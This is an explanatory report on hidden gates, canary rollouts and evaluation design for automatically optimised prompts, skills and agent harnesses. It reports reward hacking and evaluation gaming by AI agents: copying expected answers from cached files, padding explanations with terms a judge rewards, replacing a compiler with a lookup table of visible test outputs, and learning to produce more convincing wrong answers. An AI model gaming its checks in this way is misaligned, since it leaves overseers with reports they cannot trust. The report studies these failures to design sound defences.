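# Hidden gates and canary rollouts for automatically optimised AI components

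## Automatically optimised components and how they reach users

A hidden gate and a canary rollout are two checks that an organisation can run on a new version of an AI component before it replaces the old one. The hidden gate is a pass-or-fail test whose cases and scores are kept from whatever produced the new version. The canary rollout comes later and gives the new version a small share of real use alongside the current version. Operators then increase that share in steps or withdraw the new version. Software companies have staged their releases for well over a decade, and machine-learning researchers have kept test data separate from training data for much longer. More recently, it has become common for an automatic optimiser to write the changes, try each one against a set of tests, and keep whatever scores best.

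In this report, the incumbent is the version now in service, and a candidate is a new version proposed for release. The development judge is the set of tests, metric or language model whose scores the optimiser tries to raise. The gate holder is the process, team or outside body that keeps the hidden cases and issues the verdict.

A component is any replaceable part of an AI system, and most are text or code. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system as a set of modules, each with its own model weights and prompt (the standing instruction that a language model receives with each request), plus control code that decides which module runs when. In one of the paper's examples, the starting prompt is a single line asking for a search query. The optimised version is many paragraphs long and includes the tip that a question about a whole region's population needs a search for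 the region, even if the first document covered only one parish.

A skill is a document of procedures for one kind of task, which the system inserts into the model's context. The final skills in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) were roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Agent code, often called a harness, is the program around the model that fetches documents, keeps memory and calls tools. *Meta-Harness* (2026) searches over versions of that program, and warns that a small change to retrieval or memory code can alter behaviour many steps later. Routing rules decide which model, tool or workflow handles a request. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists them among the things an agent may change about itself. Some systems also change model weights. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy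 Optimization* (2026) alternates between searching for better agent code with the weights fixed and training the weights.

### One round of optimisation

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) divides the optimisation loop into a solver that does tasks, a proposer that writes updates, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The optimiser consults this gate on every round. This gate is different from a hidden gate, and most of this subject depends on that distinction.

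In SkillOpt, a language model with frozen weights works through a batch of training tasks using the current skill. The harness logs every message, tool call and output, along with a score between 0 and 1. A second model, the optimiser, separates the failures from the successes and reads them in small groups. Groups reveal recurring mistakes, such as searching the wrong source or writing the answer in the wrong format, whereas a single transcript tends to suggest a fix for that case alone. The optimiser then proposes edits that add, delete or replace rules in the skill. The system merges these proposals, removes duplicates and advice that fits only one example, ranks the rest by expected usefulness, and applies the top few. Yang and colleagues cap the number of edits because an unlimited rewrite can erase rules that were working, and by default the cap shrinks as the search goes on.

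The same frozen model then runs the edited skill on a separate set of cases, the selection split. The system keeps the edit only if the average score strictly rises. Otherwise, it keeps the old skill and logs the failed edit with the drop in score it caused. The optimiser reads this log before proposing more edits. When the search ends, the system exports the skill s with the highest average (1/n) Σ r(x, s), where x runs over the n selection cases and r(x, s) is the score of skill s on case x.

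The final skills came from only one to four accepted edits. The gains can still be large. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% with no skill and 80.7% with an optimised one, on test cases that the search had not used. The developers measured this themselves on a benchmark, not in live service, and reported it in a preprint.

Other loops differ mostly in their rule for accepting edits. *TeleTune* (2026) also keeps an edit only if a score rises on separate cases, and ends each stage after five steps in a row without an accepted edit, or after 25 steps in total. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares several methods for evolving skills. One requires a higher average and limits how much individual cases may get worse. Another saves any new document that is nonempty and differs from the old one, without checking performance, so the "optimised" component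 may be no better than the one it replaces.

GEPA, an optimiser in current use, picks a prompt that does best on at least one case, has a language model read the prompt's transcripts and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrite if it scores higher on a small batch. DSPy, a library for building programs out of language-model calls, includes several optimisers. BootstrapRS generates worked examples to put in the prompt, MIPROv2 searches for better instructions, and BootstrapFinetune builds datasets and uses them to adjust the weights. SIMBA looks for cases where the outputs vary a great deal, then writes a rule or adds a successful answer as an example. DSPy leaves the choice among these optimisers to the developer, according to its *Optimizers* page.

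Evolutionary program search applies the same idea to code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and language models generate variants of the program. Only the top-ranked correct variants join the pool used to generate later ones.

### Who sees which data

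All of these methods split their data, but the names for the parts are inconsistent. "Held-out" is especially ambiguous because it can mean held out from the model that writes the edits, from the whole loop, or from everyone except an independent tester. It is safer to classify the data by who sees the cases, who sees the scores, and how often.

| Data | Who sees the cases | Who sees the scores | How often |
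|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The optimiser, with full transcripts | The optimiser | Every round |
| Development | The development judge, and sometimes the optimiser | The optimiser | For nearly every candidate |
| Validation | The developers | The developers, when they choose between finished candidates | Several times per release |
| Hidden test | The gate holder | The gate holder; everyone else learns only pass or fail | Once per frozen candidate |

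By this classification, SkillOpt's selection split is development data, although Yang and colleagues call it a held-out validation set. The optimiser receives the drop in score that each rejected edit caused on those cases, though it does not learn from the cases directly. GEPA's selection set is also development data, because Agrawal and colleagues use the score on each case to decide which prompt to rewrite next. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a program search tested on packing items into bins, the agent never sees the 100 sequences used in the formal evaluation. However, it reads a description of how to generate such sequences, and the evaluator returns a fitness score, so hiding the sequences only partly protects the evaluation.

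*StarHarness* (2026) shows its proposer the search tasks, hides a set of selection tasks from it where one exists, and reserves a third set for the final evaluation. Meta-Harness also keeps test results from its proposer. It runs the test only at the end, on every candidate still on the Pareto frontier (those that no other candidate beats on all measures at once). A developer who copies this design and then releases the finalist with the best test score has used the test set as validation data.

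The audit that Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) built in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* is the closest of these to a hidden gate. It runs the candidate and the current version on hidden cases that overlap with neither the training cases nor the agent's own tests, and it returns a single bit, accept or reject. Guo and colleagues measured the result with a separate evaluation that never influenced any decision, which kept it from becoming another target for the agent to adapt to.

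Lonkar's practical rule is that the audit data stay closed until the developers have committed to the candidate, the comparison version, the metrics, the margins and the analysis. If anyone then changes the candidate because of the result, those cases no longer count as fresh for the changed version. Labelling a folder "test" does not satisfy the rule, because the rule concerns where the results go.

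### From development score to full release

A support assistant might handle 100,000 requests a day and resolve 80% of them. An optimiser rewrites its prompt, and the development judge scores the new prompt at 88%. If that score held for live requests, releasing the new prompt would cut unresolved requests from 20,000 a day to 12,000.

There are two reasons to hesitate. The 80% comes from live service and the 88% is a judge's estimate on development cases, so the difference between them does not yet measure an improvement. The 88% may also be too high even by the same judge's scoring, because the optimiser picked this prompt for its high score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), for instance, a prompt chosen on 24 tasks showed a smaller gain on 500 unseen ones.

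The development score is fast enough for the loop to compute for every edit, but it shows only that the candidate prompt beat its rivals under the judge that guided the search. The candidate therefore goes through further checks before release, starting with those that use the fewest resources and expose the fewest users.

At the hidden gate, the developers freeze the prompt, and the gate holder runs it and the incumbent on the same hidden cases, which played no part in the search. This is the first fair comparison between the two, and it also covers things the optimiser was not trying to improve. Lonkar's version of the rule requires a meaningful gain on at least one primary metric, named in advance, and no loss beyond a stated margin on any protected capability. For the support assistant, the primary metric would be the share of requests resolved, and a protected capability might be handing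 angry or vulnerable customers to a human. However, someone still has to choose the hidden cases, and they usually come from past traffic.

A shadow run tests the candidate on live requests instead of a selected set. The system copies each request to the candidate and discards its reply. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company ships software, calls this technique traffic teeing. Operators learn how the candidate handles real inputs at real volume, including its speed, its cost and how often its tool calls fail. They cannot learn whether it resolves requests, because the customer's next message responds to the current version's reply. Shadowing also has side effects. For example, if the two versions share a cache, the duplicate traffic makes the cache look more effective than it is.

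The canary rollout is the first step at which customers read the candidate's answers and react to them, so it is the first direct measurement of what the 88% figure was meant to predict. It also limits the damage by starting with a small share of traffic and widening in stages. If the new prompt actually resolves 76% of requests, a full release would leave 4,000 more customers a day without an answer, while a canary on 1% of traffic would leave 40. Some components should not go straight from the gate to live use even at that scale. For an agent that can modify records or trigger outside workflows, Lonkar suggests a shadow run or human approval of each action, since restoring the old configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done.

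Full release exposes faults that appear only under full load or with very rare requests. It also removes the concurrent baseline, which is the group still on the incumbent prompt. During the canary, Monday mornings and outages affect both groups, so their resolution rates can be compared. Once everyone is on the new prompt, a fall in the resolution rate could come from the prompt or from other conditions that week.

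The candidate must not change at any point along this path. Lonkar points out that if an agent edits itself during the canary, operators are monitoring something that never passed the audit. His framework combines the audit, the canary and the final commitment into one procedure, but it is still a proposal. Its only experiment is a statistical simulation, and he claims no validation on a real agent.

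### The several meanings of "canary"

Canary rollouts are named after the caged canaries that coal miners carried underground because toxic gas would overcome the birds first. *Canary Release* (2014), an entry on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, defines the technique as rolling a change out to a small subset of users before everyone gets it. It refers readers to Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery*, and notes that teams had already used the practice for some time, though the name might be unfamiliar, and that it is sometimes called "phased rollout" or "incremental rollout". Facebook used several canaries in sequence, the first visible only to its own employees. Thoughtworks' *1% canary* (2018) recommended starting with about 1% of users.

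An A/B test, like a canary, runs two versions at once and divides users between them. *Canary Release* advises keeping the two practices separate, because a canary looks for faults and should finish in minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test compares variants to test a hypothesis and can need days of data. Google, however, describes canarying as effectively an A/B testing process. The distinction works well for ordinary software, where a bad release often crashes or returns errors. It works less well for an optimised prompt, where the likely fault is a few points of lost quality with no error message, and detecting that takes a sample closer in size to an A/B test's.

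In a blue-green switch, engineers keep two complete copies of the service, one live and one idle. They install the new version on the idle copy and then move all the traffic to it at once. They can switch back just as quickly, but every user gets the new version at the same moment, so engineers can only compare results from before and after the switch.

The word "canary" has two more uses in AI evaluation, and neither involves live traffic. Some authors use "canary case" for a planted impossible case, which is a test item that no honest system can pass, such as a question whose recorded answer is deliberately wrong. A candidate that passes it has seen the answer key or tampered with the scoring. A canary string is a long random identifier that dataset makers put in their files. Developers can filter out any training document that contains it, and a model that can complete the string has probably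 trained on the files.

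## How an optimiser raises its judge's score without improving the component

The support assistant's new prompt scored 88% with the development judge. Suppose it resolves no more requests in live use than the old one. There are three possible explanations for the score. The prompt may have done well by chance on the cases in the development set (selection on noise). It may produce answers that the judge wrongly passes (exploitation of the judge's errors). Or it may be a real improvement, but only on the kinds of request in the development set (a development set narrower than real use).

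An optimiser tries many candidates and keeps the highest scorer, which makes it more likely that a higher score comes from luck, the judge's errors, or improvement on only a narrow range of requests. These causes need different tests. New cases scored by the same judge will expose luck but not the judge's errors, and they will reveal narrow improvement only if they cover a wider range of requests.

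### Selection on noise

Suppose an optimiser writes 40 candidate prompts, each of which truly resolves 80% of requests, and a judge that makes no mistakes scores each prompt on 50 cases. A prompt's score still depends on which cases it gets, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

If the 40 scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest is on average 2.16 standard errors, or about 12 points, above the true value. The optimiser will therefore typically report a best score of around 92% for a prompt whose true score is still 80%. (An exact count, which allows for each prompt resolving a whole number of cases, gives a little over 11 points.) The support assistant's 88% is unimpressive, since 40 useless rewrites would usually produce a higher score.

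The overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so scoring each prompt on 200 cases halves it to about 6 points. It grows much more slowly with the number of candidates, and going from 40 to 80 adds only about 1.5 points.

In practice, the scores are not independent, because the optimiser runs every candidate on the same 50 cases. Nearly every prompt resolves the easy cases and fails the hardest ones. An easy set therefore raises all 40 scores together without helping one candidate beat another. Only the cases on which candidates get different results can produce a lucky winner. If any two candidates' scores have correlation ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 12 points to about 8.6. Candidates from an optimiser are often edits of one another, which should raise the correlation further. The luck that all candidates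 share cancels when the incumbent runs on the same cases, but remains when someone compares a development score with a figure from live service.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the top scorer tends to be both better and luckier than average. Picking it can still be the right decision. But when the true differences are small compared with the noise, the choice is close to random, and the winner may be worse than the incumbent.

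*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* measured how much of a gain can disappear this way. The GEPA optimiser produced seven candidates, and the best raised the reward on 24 validation tasks from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 tasks about other topics, the gain was 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), about 60% smaller.

Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were facts copied from the training tasks, so the researchers tested whether memorisation explained the inflated score. They ran the prompt on the 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same articles. The copied facts earned no extra reward, even on the questions they came from. The remaining explanation is selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, though this is inferred by elimination. Some of the gain was real, since the average improvement on unseen tasks was 0.107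 across three separate runs of the optimiser.

### Exploiting the judge's errors

Random errors in judging only add noise to the score, but an optimiser can easily exploit consistent ones. If the judge passes any answer that sounds confident, for instance, the optimiser can raise the score by making answers sound confident, and rerunning the test will give the same inflated result.

Researchers who train models on human preferences encountered this problem first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The reward model's score kept rising, while a separate "gold" measure of quality rose at first and then fell. Later papers found over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preference data, and others found that combining several reward models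 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect in a language-model judge with no answer key. A small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems and judged its own answers, and Zhou trained it to favour the answers it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers, checked against a key the model never saw, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, with everything else unchanged, the inflation in the pass rate did not appear.

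A judge's errors can raise a component's score above its true accuracy by at most the share of its answers that are wrong. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f. The gap between this pass rate and the true accuracy is (1 − a)f − am, which cannot exceed 1 − a. The judge's errors can therefore add at most 20 points for a component that is right 80% of the time, but up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points.

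Prompt optimisers mostly select among candidates instead of training weights, so another of Zhou's experiments is closer to what they do. A model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem, and Zhou kept the one the judge rated highest. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the real pass rate on hidden unit tests grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with 16, while the real pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. When Zhou repeated the training experiment with a Gemma model, inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

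### PROCTOR's failures in production

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation in production. The work covered ten test suites, nine for reviewing contracts and compliance documents and one for rating code quality. Wahi counts eleven types of evaluation failure, although the catalogue has twelve entries:

| Source of the error | Failure | Example |
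|---|---|---|
| Judge | Leniency | Gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to code that never released its memory; a human expert gave 1 |
| Judge | Wrong order of severity | Failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month term and ignoring a stray semicolon |
| Judge | Fixed wording | Failed a correct explanation that lacked an expected phrase |
| Judge | Score before reasons | Picked a number, then wrote a justification for it |
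| Scoring code | Parser fallback | Turned unreadable output into a middling score |
| Scoring code | Output format | Crashed on correct answers that came as a list |
| Scoring code | Overlap threshold | Failed correct quotations that left out boilerplate |
| Labels | Inverted labels | Marked a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses |
| Labels | Malformed case | Required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation |
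| Optimisation | Answer key in reach | Agents read the expected answers from cached files |
| Optimisation | Judge's favoured terms | The optimiser filled explanations with words the judge rewarded |
| Optimisation | Small tuning set | A judge prompt matched the reference scores on 80% of 15 code directories, but on only 52% of all 54 |

In an early prototype, a parser fallback made a prompt with no scoring rubric look like an improvement. The component being optimised was itself a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One candidate replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the model returned prose without any ratings. The scoring code could not parse this and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The human ratings were on average closer to 3 than to the 4s and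 5s that the original judge tended to give, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection step promoted the placeholder prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it, but the tally in the same report lists it among the candidates rejected by automatic checks.

In a compliance suite, a judge compared each of the agent's explanations with a reference and gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. The optimiser added a preamble full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not improve. A developer looking at the scores could not have told this from a real improvement.

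Agents with access to the file system inflated their scores on six suites by finding cached results of earlier evaluations and copying out the expected text. On a contract suite of 47 cases they scored 100%, but the same skill scored 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools. They also scored 100% on the other five suites, where baselines without copying were between 35.3% and 88.9%. A malformed case accidentally exposed the cheating, as a planted impossible case would. Agents reported a full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of a contract would support.

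These three failures left the component unimproved or, in the case of the empty prompt, useless. The inverted labels made an agent's correct report that a contract lacked its tax clauses count as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the working tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score.

PROCTOR, the system Wahi now uses, divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a small edit, and a third, the Teacher, grades the edit against a rubric. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or change the prompt. The agent applies an edit only if it passes both a set of mechanical checks and the Teacher's grading, and keeps the edit only if the prompt's pass rate on the training cases does not fall.

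The mechanical checks allow one new example and usually no more than two changed instructions. They reject instructions to read files or run commands, and they confirm that the prompt still parses and specifies the same output. The Teacher cannot overrule them. Over about fifty rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 edits. The Teacher had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%.

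This arrangement protects against an exploitable Teacher, but it protects much less against an exploitable judge. In the suites with free-text answers, a language model still decides whether each answer passes, and so determines R. A short edit that adds a preamble of terms the judge scores highly would pass every mechanical check and raise R. PROCTOR also freezes a held-out set at the start of a run. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. This is some evidence against memorisation, but the same judge scored both sets, so an edit that exploited the judge would have raised both pass rates.

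Wahi is the sole author, used a single family of models, ran most tests only once, and cannot release the systems for others to check. The test suites had 9 to 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. Most held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points. The report is good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, but, as Wahi warns, its catalogue does not show how common they are.

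### A development set narrower than real use

Even a judge with no errors can only score the cases it is given. If the support assistant's development set consists mostly of billing questions, an optimiser can raise the score by making the prompt better at billing, even if its performance on other questions stays the same or gets worse. An agent that writes its own tests has a similar problem, because it tends to test the cases it already thought to handle.

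*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. A coding agent received a specification and a visible set of tests, and a search loop repeatedly prompted it to improve the program. Each visible test covered one feature. The hidden tests combined those features as a user would, but required nothing beyond the specification. The gap, Δ = s_val − s_test, is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

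Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In one SQL database task, a program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups in separate pieces of code that shared no information, so a query that needed all three failed.

The gap tended to grow with the size of the job. At the 90th percentile, where the worst tenth of runs begins, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). More search did not reliably narrow the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened as the search went on.

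In the most extreme case, the agent was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through a real compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The program returned the stored output for each input and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

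Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. By their own classification, deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare, and most failures came from features that did not work together. Some of those programs may have been too hard for the agent to get right. The effect of adding tests of combined features to the visible set also suggests this, since the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task but grew by 25 on the C compiler. The cause of the gap matters little for a release decision, because a program could score 100% on the visible tests and still mostly fail in realistic use.

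With very small development sets, it is hard to tell narrowness from noise. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) optimised the prompts of a three-agent panel that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The original prompts got 15 of 24 development cases right, and two optimised versions each got 16. On 120 held-out cases from six datasets, one optimised version scored 59.17% and the other 50.83%, while the original prompts scored 53.33%. A developer who chose the second version would have replaced the original prompts with ones that scored lower on the held-out cases.

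Even the better version's gain may be partly due to luck. Ji compared seven alternatives with the original, and the winner's gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven comparisons. Repeated runs of the original prompts also differed by about 3.3 points. The gain was 5 points on a second set of 120 cases, which is encouraging but still exploratory.

### Whether a better judge solves the problem

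A better judge should help with exploitation, though it would not widen the development set or remove the effect of chance. Developers have tried several ways to improve the judge.

The easiest remedy is to improve the judge's instructions. Wahi tried over six rounds to make a code-quality judge match reference scores for 54 code directories. The first prompt matched them exactly 46.3% of the time. Over the next four rounds, Wahi added tighter definitions, score caps for known defects and step-by-step checks, but agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, Wahi changed only the output order, making the judge give its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This result is suggestive, but human experts had scored only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39, so the experiment mostly measured how well one model agreed with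 another.

In Zhou's maths experiment, neither a larger judge nor a panel of judges solved the problem. A judge with 14 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the model it was judging, still accepted 77% of the wrong answers after training. A panel of three judges from different model families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55%. When Zhou then trained the model against the panel, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a separate judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

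Making the judge answer first did work. In commit-first judging, the judge writes down its own solution before comparing it with the candidate's answer, and accepts the candidate only if the two match. When Zhou instead told the judge to recompute the answer with the candidate's already in view, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Committing first reduced this to 1.2%, because an independent judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems.

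This also means that commit-first judging depends on how well the judge can do the task itself. In Zhou's coding experiment, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search generated 96 candidate solutions per run for each of four small Python tasks, guided half by visible tests and half by the judge. Gozel counted a candidate as fooling the evaluator if it scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

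One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With a standard judge from a popular evaluation library, 90 candidates fooled the evaluator in one run and 93 in another. The winning program also merged intervals that did not touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, no candidate fooled the evaluator in either run.

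On a second task, parsing written durations, the same change increased the number of candidates that fooled the evaluator from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input, and in one run the search settled on programs whose hidden-test score was 0.667, exactly the same as the judge's.

Gozel suggests a simple precaution: have the judge solve the tasks beforehand and check its answers against the hidden tests. The frontier judge failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the failure. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, so its success there may have depended on committing to one of its better answers. A smaller model from the same family solved the interval task every time and was rarely fooled on it, even without committing first. The evidence comes from only four small tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect.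 Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel examined the default judges in eight evaluation frameworks and found 24 for which it would make sense. None of the 24 committed to an answer first, and nine used the recompute instruction that had failed in Zhou's test. The method suits maths problems, which have one answer to match, better than customer service, where a judge cannot write down in advance the one reply that would satisfy a customer.

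For open-ended work, developers can instead rescore the finished candidate with a judge from another model family. If the optimiser has exploited a quirk of one judge, the gain should shrink under another. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. With the original judge, their question-answering prompts had beaten a rival optimiser's by 0.18 on a five-point scale. With four judges from three other families, the lead was between 0.09 and 0.20. These results support the ranking of the two optimisers, but they do not show how much either improved on its starting prompt.

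Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, optimised prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions using either a lenient or a strict judge, then had the other judge score the results on 2,541 questions. All eight combinations still improved on the starting prompt, by 1.00 to 12.06 points. Prompts optimised with the lenient judge carried over better to the other judge. The best of them gained 12.06 points under the strict judge, twice as much as a prompt optimised directly for that judge. The strict judge's feedback had filled prompts with narrow rules about particular cases. Optimising against a panel of judges did not help much. The resulting prompt gained 0.99 points under one judge and lost 0.78 under the other.

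Gains often survive a change of judge. A gain that disappears is a clear warning, but one that survives is weaker evidence that the component improved, because judges from different families can share the same errors. In Zhou's experiment, one Qwen model learned to produce wrong answers that were also more convincing to judges from other families. A Llama judge went from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 57%, and a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%. Rescoring with either judge would have shown an improvement, although the share of correct answers was still about 20%.

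## How a hidden gate compares a candidate with the version in service

The support assistant's new prompt reaches the gate with a development score of 88%, which may reflect luck, a lenient judge or a narrow set of cases. The gate holder ignores that score and compares the prompt afresh with the version in service.

### One gate decision

The developers first freeze everything that can change the candidate's replies: the prompt, the exact version of the model, the tool definitions, and settings such as the randomness of the output. They compute a hash of those files, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The gate holder records the hash, and the release system deploys only files that match it. The developers cannot hash a model that they reach through a provider's interface, so they can only record its version name and hope that the provider does not change the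 model.

Before any test runs, the gate holder writes down the rule for accepting a candidate. For the support assistant, the rule might require the candidate to resolve at least 2 percentage points more requests than the incumbent, and to score no more than 1 point lower on handing vulnerable customers to a human. The rule also has to cover crashes and missing results, because anyone who decides how to count them after seeing the scores can influence the outcome.

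Both versions then run on the same hidden cases. The current version is measured again because reusing its score from last month, though it would halve the number of runs, would mix the effect of the new prompt with everything else that had changed since. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that tests new instructions for a coding agent. It measures the current instructions again in every comparison and alternates between the two versions, so that a slow server or a model update in the middle of the test affects both. As a check, Giampieri measured one unchanged set of instructions twice, in separate batches. The pass rates differed by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 7.3), which someone could easily have mistaken for an effect.

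The gate holder compares the candidate with the version in service case by case. A win is a case that only the candidate gets right, and a loss is a case that only the version in service gets right. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. With 70 wins and 40 losses on 1,000 cases, the candidate's accuracy is 3 percentage points higher.

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to either version, such as an expired login. Cortex treats these as invalid and repeats the comparison. Skipping that step hurt one of Giampieri's runs. A new money-handling rule had won five attempts and lost none, but the tool could not tell in seven attempts whether the rule had loaded, so it called for a rerun. The model that proposes rules instead discarded the rule and wrote a narrower replacement, which passed. That replacement and a later money rule together applied to only five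 files, and neither loaded in any of 30 attempts at unseen money tasks. The pass rate on those tasks was 26.7% with or without them.

If the candidate passes, it moves on to a shadow run or a canary. If it fails, the incumbent stays in service, along with everything that belongs with it. A rejected candidate's new tests should also be discarded, since they may have been written to suit it.

### What to put in the hidden set

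Most of the hidden set should be ordinary requests, in roughly the proportions they arrive in, because these give the best estimate of the overall effect. The set should also include past failures, to check that earlier fixes still work. Rare groups, such as customers writing in a less common language, need more cases than their share of traffic, or there will be too few to measure the effect on them. Protected capabilities need their own cases for the same reason.

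The balance between easy and hard cases also affects which changes the gate can detect. A case that the incumbent always fails can reveal an improvement but not a loss, and the reverse is true of a case that it always passes. A hidden set made up only of cases that the incumbent still fails therefore cannot reveal a loss.

Cortex turns a past failure into a test case by saving the broken code, the developer's original request and a script that checks the fix. It uses the case only if the script fails on the broken code, passes on the fixed code, and still passes without any tests the developer added. Without that last condition, an agent could solve the problem and still fail because it had not written the same test as the developer.

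Even a well-balanced set can mislead if the gate holder looks only at the average. Suppose the support assistant's results were as follows:

| Requests | Cases | Incumbent correct | Candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 760 (80%) | 817 (86%) |
| Vulnerable customers who need a human | 50 | 45 (90%) | 25 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 805 (80.5%) | 842 (84.2%) |

The candidate raises the average by 3.7 points but fails half the customers who most need help. A gate with a separate limit for that group would block the release.

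Losses can also be scattered across cases that have nothing obvious in common. An edit that fixes 21 cases and breaks 20 still raises the average. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured these losses when the SkillOpt optimiser kept any edit that raised the average. Depending on the model and benchmark, the accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases that the skill had been solving.

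SAGE's alternative to comparing averages accepts an edit only if wins outnumber losses even when each loss counts for more than one win, the margin is too large to attribute to chance, and the edit breaks only a limited share of the cases already solved. This reduced the share of broken cases in 19 of 20 settings and raised final scores by 8.73 points on average. The score gain is the better evidence, because a rule that limits broken cases will reduce them almost by definition. SAGE reuses the same validation cases throughout the search, so this is a development gate rather than a hidden one, but averages cause the same problem in both.

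*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on self-rewriting agents in credit decisions, lets a candidate lose up to 0.5% of the cases that the version in service gets right. It explains that allowing no losses fails because a language model's answers vary from run to run, so almost any change will turn some correct answer wrong by chance. Cortex allows no loss on tasks that the version in service passed every time, but it repeats a task that got worse before rejecting a candidate for that reason alone.

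### The Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop

Guo and colleagues designed a hidden audit, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), for agents that rewrite both a program and the tests used to judge it. Such an agent can raise its score by improving the program, but also by writing easier tests, even without intending to cheat.

In each round, the agent submits a new program with new tests. SEAL scores the incumbent program (b) and the candidate (c) on hidden cases, and accepts the candidate if

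c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

Here ρ is the fraction of the incumbent's score that a candidate may lose, and δ_min is the minimum allowance in points. If ρ were 0.1 and δ_min were 1, a candidate would need at least 18 points against an incumbent that scored 20. Against an incumbent that scored 5, it would need at least 4, because the minimum allowance is larger than 10% of 5. Without the minimum, the gate would leave almost no room for noise when the incumbent's score is low.

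Guo and colleagues give four conditions that the gate must meet:

| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The system, not the agent, chooses the audit cases | The agent picks easy cases |
| The agent cannot see the cases or scores | The agent adapts its program to the audit |
| The agent learns only "accept" or "reject" | The audit score becomes a new target |
| A candidate that clearly gets worse never replaces the incumbent | The audit detects damage but does not stop it |

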